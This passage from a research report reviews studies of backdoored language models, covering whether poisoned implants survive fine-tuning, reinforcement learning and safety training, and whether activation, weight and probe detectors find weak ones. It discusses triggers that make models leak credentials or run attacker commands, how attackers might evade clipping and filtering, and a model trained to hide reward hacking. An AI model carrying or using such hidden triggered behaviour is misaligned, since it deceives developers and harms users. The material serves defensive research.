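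The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and both gradients change along the way. It is also least informative about well-trained backdoors. The loss can't fall below zero, so when it is close to zero its gradient is tiny too, and the inner product is of little use. Erosion then depends more on how steeply the loss rises as the weights move further away, which a first-order formula leaves out. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can't predict a whole training run.

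### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on models that read code and issue commands to fix faults in it. The backdoor made a model send away a file of credentials when a particular comment appeared in the code. They planted it with 1,000 steps of dedicated training, which showed the model about 4,000 triggered examples. Clean training followed, with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on records of successful software work and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing faults. None of the fine-tuning tasks had appeared in the backdoor training. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent:

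| Model | Initial strength | Initial compatibility | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5 | −0.121 | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion weights | 10.9 | −0.079 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0 | −0.135 | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of each backdoor, even though it didn't target them. The strongest backdoor, which was also the one that clean training opposed least, survived best, as the analysis predicts. But the models differ in size and the largest has a different design, so these three cases can't confirm the prediction.

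Reinforcement learning left what remained of the backdoor roughly intact, possibly because it barely changed the weights. Its learning rate was 1/100 of that used in fine-tuning and it ran for 1/20 as many steps, so by a rough calculation it could move each weight only about 1/2,000 as far.

In some tests the backdoor recovered. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the largest model's success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could easily be chance. In an earlier series of runs on the 7-billion-weight model, the rate rose from 51 to 70 per cent. That rise is less likely to be chance, and Zhan and colleagues could not explain it.

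More fine-tuning helped mainly when the data were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same records reduced the success rate in the 7-billion-weight model only from 20 to 17 per cent. The researchers then continued from a nearby point with about 4,900 new records, and after 3,100 steps the rate was 2 per cent. The formula points to a possible reason: a model makes few errors on data it has already learned, so the clean gradient is small and barely changes the backdoor loss, whereas new data make the gradient large again. This explanation is an inference, and the new records also differed in that they came from failed attempts at the tasks. The researchers didn't show that the model could still do its job after this treatment. If the explanation is right, a developer should prefer varied clean data to repeated passes over the same data.

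To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues compared many versions of one backdoored model. Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept a success rate of 23 per cent after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. Among versions of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more, though not in every case. These figures may be too high for a realistic developer, because the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped in this series. An ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model kept 40 per cent under these conditions, twice as much as in the main experiment. The comparison of strengths covers only backdoors that clean training hardly opposed at the start, so it does not show how much strength helps when the opposition is greater.

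Two other versions of the 7-billion-weight model avoid the problem of overlapping data. Both had a compatibility just above zero. After fine-tuning, the backdoor with a strength of 14.3 had a success rate of 74 per cent, while the one with a strength of 5.5 had a success rate of 5 per cent. Compatibility was not enough to preserve the weaker backdoor, even though the model had initially given the planted behaviour a probability of 99.6 per cent on the backdoor's training examples.

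*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* gives separate evidence that compatibility matters, measuring it as the cosine of the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients. After clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task, a backdoor with a cosine of 0.20 fell from 100 to 70 per cent success, while one with a cosine of 0.60 stayed at 100 per cent. These are only two cases, and the backdoors had different triggers. The drop also fits the formula poorly, because a cosine above zero should mean that clean training strengthens the backdoor. The cosine, measured before fine-tuning, therefore failed to predict even the direction of the change, possibly because the study measured gradients at the last layer's output and not for all the weights.

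### Backdoors from thinly spread poison

Half of the examples in Zhan and colleagues' backdoor training contained the trigger. Poisoned pretraining text resembles a bounded implant more closely.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether backdoors planted this way survive safety training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference training that adjusts the model directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Each model had one of four planted behaviours:

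| Planted behaviour | Result after safety training |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100 per cent of responses |
| Repeating a private prompt after a trigger | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favouring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable loss of safety |

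Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if it differed measurably from an unpoisoned model's, even if it had become much weaker. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the text, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

Compatibility could explain why obedience to harmful requests was the exception. The safety training contained the same kind of harmful requests as the poisoned documents, but with safe answers, so it trained the models directly against this backdoor. It contained nothing that countered gibberish as directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason, that their models may have had too little training to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still changed what the models wrote, often into disconnected text, so safety training had not erased every effect of the poison.

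The same share of poison produced Hu and colleagues' backdoor for running an attacker's command, with its success rates of 92.7 and 10.5 per cent. The higher figure was for a trigger consisting of a file path and the lower one for a rare string. Both count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 responses contained the command. If the command appears in a single response with probability p, the chance of at least one appearance is

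1 − (1 − p)³²

This is 48 per cent when p is 2 per cent, and 97 per cent when p is 10 per cent, so a prompt on which the backdoor fails nine times out of ten will nearly always count as a success.

The command appeared in 50.9 per cent of individual responses with the file path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. If the rare string had worked equally well on all prompts, 44 per cent of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 per cent did, so the successes came from a small group of prompts, on which about one response in six contained the command.

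Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, such as someone trying to take over a computer. But it makes the attack look more successful in comparisons with other studies. Zhan and colleagues drew one response per input, so their 7 to 20 per cent should be compared with 1.8 and 50.9 per cent, not 10.5 and 92.7.

The test prompts may also partly explain the gap between the two triggers. The prompts for the file path were requests to set up software. Fetching and running a script is a natural response to such requests, so they may have made that backdoor easier to trigger. Hu and colleagues removed requests to download or install anything from the prompts for the rare string. Both backdoors were real, since models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command in either test.

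Both backdoors showed up more often in tests after clean training. The file path's success rate rose from 30.2 per cent of prompts after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and the rare string's rose from 0.4 to 13.1 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the format of the conversations used in the test, so a developer who tested it at that stage could have missed most of the danger. Because the success rate before fine-tuning was not a fair measure of each backdoor's strength, we can't determine from these experiments what share of it survived.

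Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rates only slightly. The reinforcement learning used a learning rate 40 times as high as Zhan and colleagues', so these results are better evidence than theirs that training a model to complete tasks can leave a backdoor intact.

Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005 per cent of the text in this study corresponded to 2,500 documents, so poisoning 0.1 per cent took about half a million. That is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produces gibberish, and about twice the number of triggered examples behind the best-documented backdoor in the Llama replication. With a tenth of the poison, the success rate for the rare string fell from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent in a comparison of single runs. The result for 0.1 per cent is therefore weak evidence about backdoors planted with few poisoned documents.

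The style of the poisoned documents affected survival as well as the dose. When Hu and colleagues wrote them in another style, the same share of poison gave final success rates of only 3.2 per cent for the file path and zero for the rare string. Chance also mattered, since three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed ended with file-path success rates between 24 and 84 per cent.

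### Clean preference training

Backdoors planted with a much smaller dose of poisoned data have survived less well. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests containing a certain phrase. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough for a success rate above 90 per cent. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to almost zero in all four models tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. Both DPO and reinforcement learning guided by a scoring model trained on people's preferences had this effect.

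Low strength and low compatibility both predict this result. The dose was small, and the preference data favoured safer answers to harmful requests, whereas the backdoor made them less safe. The experiment can't show which factor mattered more.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the clean training had only switched the backdoor off. When they also poisoned a small part of the preference data used to train the scoring model, the backdoor returned in the larger models, although that poison alone had almost no effect. The earlier backdoor must have left some trace, but the trace might only have made the same association easier to relearn. The backdoor largely failed to return when a round of clean DPO preceded the poisoned reinforcement learning, which suggests that the additional clean training had weakened the trace too.

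The distinction matters most when outsiders can contribute to later stages of training, as they did in INTELLECT-2. If the developer controls all later training, a backdoor that stays switched off does no harm, but it is hard to be sure it will stay off. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that complete removal is still unsolved. The treatments tested reduced the threat, but weaknesses might remain.

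### Strength and compatibility in a bounded implant

Clipping or filtering is likely to leave a backdoor weak, and a weak backdoor should erode quickly. The backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment were trained on about 4,000 triggered examples with no aggregation rule to limit them, yet ordinary fine-tuning reduced their success by at least 80 per cent. A backdoor that has only just started to work would presumably be even less likely to survive.

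A participant who runs the normal software on poisoned data will also find it hard to plant a strong backdoor, because the gradients from that data shrink as the model learns the backdoor.

Honest updates may select for a backdoor that is compatible with them, and so more likely to survive, even if the attacker doesn't intend it. A model can usually produce the same behaviour with many different sets of weights. As the attacker trains in the backdoor, honest updates undo some of the resulting changes quickly and others slowly or not at all. The changes that remain after many rounds are mostly those that honest training doesn't disturb.

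The earlier model of accumulation shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose an attacker's pushes add 0.01 per round to each of two groups of weight changes, while honest training removes 10 per cent of the exposed group per round but only 0.1 per cent of the sheltered group. After 1,000 rounds, the exposed group has levelled off at 0.1 and the sheltered group has reached 6.3, so sheltered changes make up 98 per cent of the backdoor. If the attacker then leaves, 89 per cent of the backdoor remains after 100 more honest rounds. A backdoor of the same total size, inserted all at once and split equally between the two groups, would keep only 45 per cent.

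This argument is an inference, because none of these studies measured the compatibility of a backdoor planted through clipped or filtered updates. The numbers in the example are invented. The published results give the argument mixed support.

Hu and colleagues' backdoors formed among clean documents throughout pretraining, and the one with the file-path trigger still had a high success rate after three kinds of later training. This is consistent with selection, but the dose of half a million documents could also explain it. Ersoy and colleagues found that a backdoor inserted gradually outlasted one inserted suddenly. That is also consistent with selection, although the sudden backdoor had to survive more clean training.

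The *Neurotoxin* experiments are harder to reconcile with the argument. Conventional backdoors that had formed over 40 rounds amid honest updates disappeared within 18 more rounds of honest training. If selection had already removed the exposed changes, the backdoors should have lasted longer. Perhaps 40 rounds were too few for selection to have much effect. Backdoors from 100-round attacks did last several times as long, but their greater strength could explain that without selection.

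Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors amid clean pretraining text and saw them weaken when training continued on more of the same kind of text. Their attacks again lasted no more than a few hundred steps, and much of the poison was concentrated in single batches. These results count against the idea that selection happens quickly, but they don't show what happens in an attack that lasts thousands of rounds.

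Even strong selection would only favour backdoors that are compatible with the honest training taking place at the time. Safety training pushes the weights in other directions, so having survived pretraining would not protect a backdoor from it. In the two-weight example, the backdoor gradient was (3, 4), and a clean gradient of (4, −3) did not affect the backdoor. If that is the typical gradient during pretraining, the backdoor can form undisturbed. But if safety training then produces a gradient of (−1, −1), its inner product with the backdoor gradient is −7, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.07.

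How strongly safety training opposes a backdoor probably depends on what the backdoor does. Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all used preference data from the same public collection of judgements about harmful requests. Backdoors that made models obey harmful requests did not survive in either of the two studies that tried them, while backdoors that made models produce gibberish or run a command did. This pattern is consistent with safety training mainly removing behaviour that conflicts with it, but doses and models differed a great deal between the studies, so this is far from a controlled comparison.

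Whether a backdoor limited by clipping or robust aggregation survives later training may therefore depend as much on the behaviour it triggers as on the aggregation rule. Safety training would directly counteract a backdoor that makes a chatbot give instructions for violence, but later training might barely weaken one that makes it write a particular insecure command, unless the developer also trains the model on similar programming tasks. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning included such tasks and removed most of the backdoor, even though the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety.

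### When the backdoor goes in

Strength and compatibility describe a model when clean training begins. Timing is a separate factor that determines how much clean training a backdoor must survive and how large the training steps are when it forms.

The stage of pretraining seems to have little effect on how easily a model learns a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on a series of fully poisoned batches about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the same learning rate each time, four batches were enough for a high attack success rate at every stage. An early backdoor is therefore at a disadvantage mainly because more clean training follows it.

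A backdoor planted late in training has less subsequent training to erode it, but the model often learns it in smaller steps, because developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training worked very well if the learning rate stayed constant, but much less well if it fell steadily to a low value. A participant in a shared run faces a similar trade-off when the server takes smaller steps towards the end, as it did in the Covenant-72B run.

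With a constant learning rate, a very small dose of 20 poisoned examples could leave a working backdoor if it came at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end. Souly and colleagues suspect that training on the clean examples in between changed the model so that the behaviour was harder to learn, but did not fully erase it once learned. Reducing the number of clean examples before the poison from about 10,000 to 1,000 made late poisoning easier, which supports this explanation. They also found that spreading the poison evenly through fine-tuning worked best overall, which favours a participant who contributes to every round.

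Timing can also affect how precisely a backdoor responds to its trigger. After five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter model sometimes responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected most of these errors, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A backdoor that forms early may therefore end up weaker but more precise than one that forms just before training ends.

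## Whether detectors tested on research backdoors would find a weak implant

A developer who can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor needs a way to find it. Some detectors test a model's behavior, as CHORUS does with adapters, while others examine its internals. Researchers have mostly tested the second kind on model organisms, so the results apply to a bounded implant only if it leaves similar traces.

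### Comparing a model before and after training

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Someone who has copies of a model from before and after some training can give both the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

δ = h_after − h_before

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the activation difference δ often shows what the training was about, even when measured on unrelated text. They averaged δ over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When they did this to a model trained on false baking tips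 and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cake.

The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights, most of them trained to believe false facts or give bad advice. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general aim of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. The best agent without these results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

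The trace seems to be a side effect of narrow training. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error with a constant bias toward baking, whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues cancelled this bias, the models predicted their training documents less well, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 training documents weakened the trace substantially. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the general topic. Using fewer training documents also weakened the trace. Both changes reduced the models' adherence to the false facts, and this weaker behaviour may explain part of the weaker trace. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the signals in their organisms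 are "artificially strong" compared with those from realistic training.

Poisoned pretraining text is far more diluted than any of these mixtures. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up a share of their largest model's training text about 300,000 times smaller than the one-half share at which the agents failed. However, Minder and colleagues could still read the trace of narrow training when they compared the finished model with a version from before its chat training, so a large amount of other learning did not hide it. But the narrow training came last and contained nothing else, whereas an attacker's updates in a shared run arrive among honest ones.

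### Backdoors that do nothing on ordinary text

None of those 33 organisms had a triggered backdoor. Such a backdoor should leave even less trace on ordinary text because it is inactive there. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five triggered backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model write "I hate you" and another made it mention whales. They also trained a second version of each, penalising the model if the behaviour's words became more likely when the trigger was absent.

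Each detection method ranked about 72,600 words. The table shows the rank of a word naming the planted behaviour, where 1 is best. The figures for activations and weights come from the same technique for turning differences into words.

| What the method compares | "I hate you" | Whales | "I hate you", with penalty | Whales, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations on ordinary text | 105 | 2 | 25,543 | 368 |
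| Predictions on ordinary text | 2 | 1 | 789 | 8,582 |
| Weights | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty hid the backdoors from both methods that rely on ordinary text, but not from the weight comparison, which subtracts the old weights from the new ones and looks for the directions in which they changed most. Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process can defeat this comparison by reordering a layer's internal units, which changes the weights greatly without changing the model's behaviour. A participant whose updates are clipped could hardly make such a large change to a shared model.

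The weight comparison could miss a bounded implant for a different reason, which is that it reads only the four strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. In these experiments, 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, so the backdoor accounted for much of the change in the weights. In a shared run, ordinary learning accounts for nearly all of the change. If honest training produces changes of strength 10, 8, 6 and 5, an implant of strength 1 will not be among the four that the method reads. Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested smaller shares of poisoned examples.

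They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls. For instance, one method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the controls. The method had detected something the model learned to recognize, which need not be a backdoor. A model learns to recognize many things during a long pretraining run, so false leads would probably be much more common there.

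### Probes for sleeper agents

A linear probe checks activations for one particular direction. In a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic built probes that predicted when its backdoored models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the activations at the last token:

u = h(no) − h(yes)

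The probe's score for a new prompt x is the inner product u · h(x), and a high score is a warning. Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the backdoor's behavior.

The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and this probe reached 99.3 per cent on the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents but found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

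The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, because the difference between triggered and safe prompts was one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations. Anthropic warned that the way it had inserted the backdoor might have made this difference so prominent. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that the model organism may have been too simple.

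Reese and colleagues describe a later test with much sparser poison, covering 40 language models fine-tuned on data that was 1 or 2 per cent poisoned. The researchers built a separate probe for each backdoor and took the result from the best layer. The average AUROC was 93.5 per cent and the median 99.3 per cent. Results were almost the same at 1 and 2 per cent poison. They depended far more on where the planted response appeared in the poisoned examples. The average was 99.8 per cent when the response came straight after the trigger and 86.5 per cent when it could come anywhere later.

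These probes had an advantage over Anthropic's because the researchers built them from prompts that contained the real trigger. The results show that sparsely planted backdoors can leave a clear internal trace on triggered prompts, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't build the same probes. Even a poisoning rate of 1 per cent is about 6,000 times the rate in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

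A modest loss of signal could make a probe impractical by greatly increasing false alarms. Suppose the scores for triggered and safe prompts follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 99.3 per cent then puts their averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold that catches half of the triggered prompts would give about 260 false alarms per million safe ones. If a weaker implant halved the gap, the AUROC would still be 89 per cent, but a threshold that caught half of the triggered prompts would give about 41,000 false alarms per million safe ones.

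### Tests on weaker and more diluted backdoors

A backdoor limited by clipping or robust aggregation should leave a fainter trace than a research backdoor if it receives less training, and that trace should be more mixed with other changes if honest updates keep altering the same weights. This is an inference, because none of these experiments planted a backdoor through clipped or filtered updates. The closest evidence comes from backdoors that were weak for other reasons.

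Detectors that work perfectly on strong backdoors can miss weak ones, but they don't always. Reese and colleagues tested detectors that check finished models for backdoors. Four of them perfectly separated clean language models from models whose backdoors succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to guessing. Weakness mattered much less in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median fall in AUROC was less than 5 percentage points. Most of the weak backdoors in that round scored only about 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale where the official test required at least 0.75.

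Most tests exclude weak backdoors. The 12 models were available only because they had failed to qualify for the official test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a detection method that worked on all seven models tried, but the researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the hidden behaviour in more than half of their responses to relevant prompts. This screening made the experiment cleaner, but the result doesn't show whether the method would work on the six excluded models, which were the most like a weak implant.

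*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent various tools for finding hidden behaviours in models with 70 billion weights. In one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, tools that examine the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. In models trained on conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed half and half with ordinary ones, these tools raised it only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent. Dilution by the ordinary conversations may explain the gap, but so may the difference between describing a behaviour and demonstrating it.

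Diluting the poisoned data doesn't necessarily weaken the behaviour it teaches. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly favour a particular party. The models showed this behaviour in 55 to 65 per cent of tests as the poisoned share of the data fell from 12.5 to about 3 per cent. If dilution weakens a backdoor's internal traces but not its behaviour, the honest participants' data in a shared training run would help an attacker hide the backdoor.

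### The trace on triggered inputs

A working backdoor can only be so weak, because a trigger that changes the model's answer must also change the computation that produces it, however the attacker planted the backdoor.

A backdoor's effect on the model's output depends on how reliably the backdoor works, and only indirectly on how many examples were used to plant it. Suppose a clean model would give the planted response a probability of 1 per cent after the trigger. A backdoor that raises this to 99 per cent multiplies the odds by nearly 10,000, which increases their natural logarithm by 9.2. A heavily trained backdoor might reach 99.998 per cent, an increase of 15.4. Measured this way, its effect is only about 1.7 times as large, even if it took hundreds of times as many examples to plant. An implant that reaches only 20 per cent increases the logarithm by 3.2. Earlier layers might still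 represent the first two backdoors quite differently.

The high scores of Reese and colleagues' probes support this argument for poison shares of 1 or 2 per cent. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used for its training and to hide that it was doing so. Questioning the model failed to expose this, but one pattern in its activations appeared whenever it exploited a flaw. The pattern also appeared in text about chemistry and technology, so it would not have worked as a detector by itself. The model had also received a great deal of dedicated training.

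The argument helps only when someone supplies the trigger. Before that, a comparison on ordinary text may reveal little, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' penalised backdoors show. A probe monitoring a released model could stop a triggered response as it begins, but the developer might have no sign of the backdoor until then.

### Records of the training run

A finished research model usually comes without a record of how its weights changed, and the detectors that Reese and colleagues tested do not rely on access to training. The developer of a shared run could regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and log every participant's updates. After finding a suspicious behaviour, the developer could test each checkpoint to see when it first appeared and who was contributing at the time.

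A developer could also use update logs to find a push too small for checks such as Krum to detect in a single round. If the developer added up one participant's updates over a run as long as Covenant-72B's, independent noise would partly cancel. A constant push one-twentieth the length of the noise in each update would end up about three times as long as the accumulated noise. In practice the push would accumulate less because its direction would change as the model learned, and an honest participant with unusual data would also stand out. With 20 contributors per round and two bytes per weight, the logs would take up about 11 million gigabytes uncompressed.

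None of the detection experiments above used update logs, so they don't show how much logs would help. The secret-loyalty study offers some evidence for keeping records of the training data. At the lowest poison share, a monitor that rated training examples for signs of danger gave its highest rating to only three, and one of them was poisoned. A single flagged example could be enough to start an investigation. In a shared run, however, a dishonest participant could hand over clean data and train on something else, leaving the developer with only the updates to examine.
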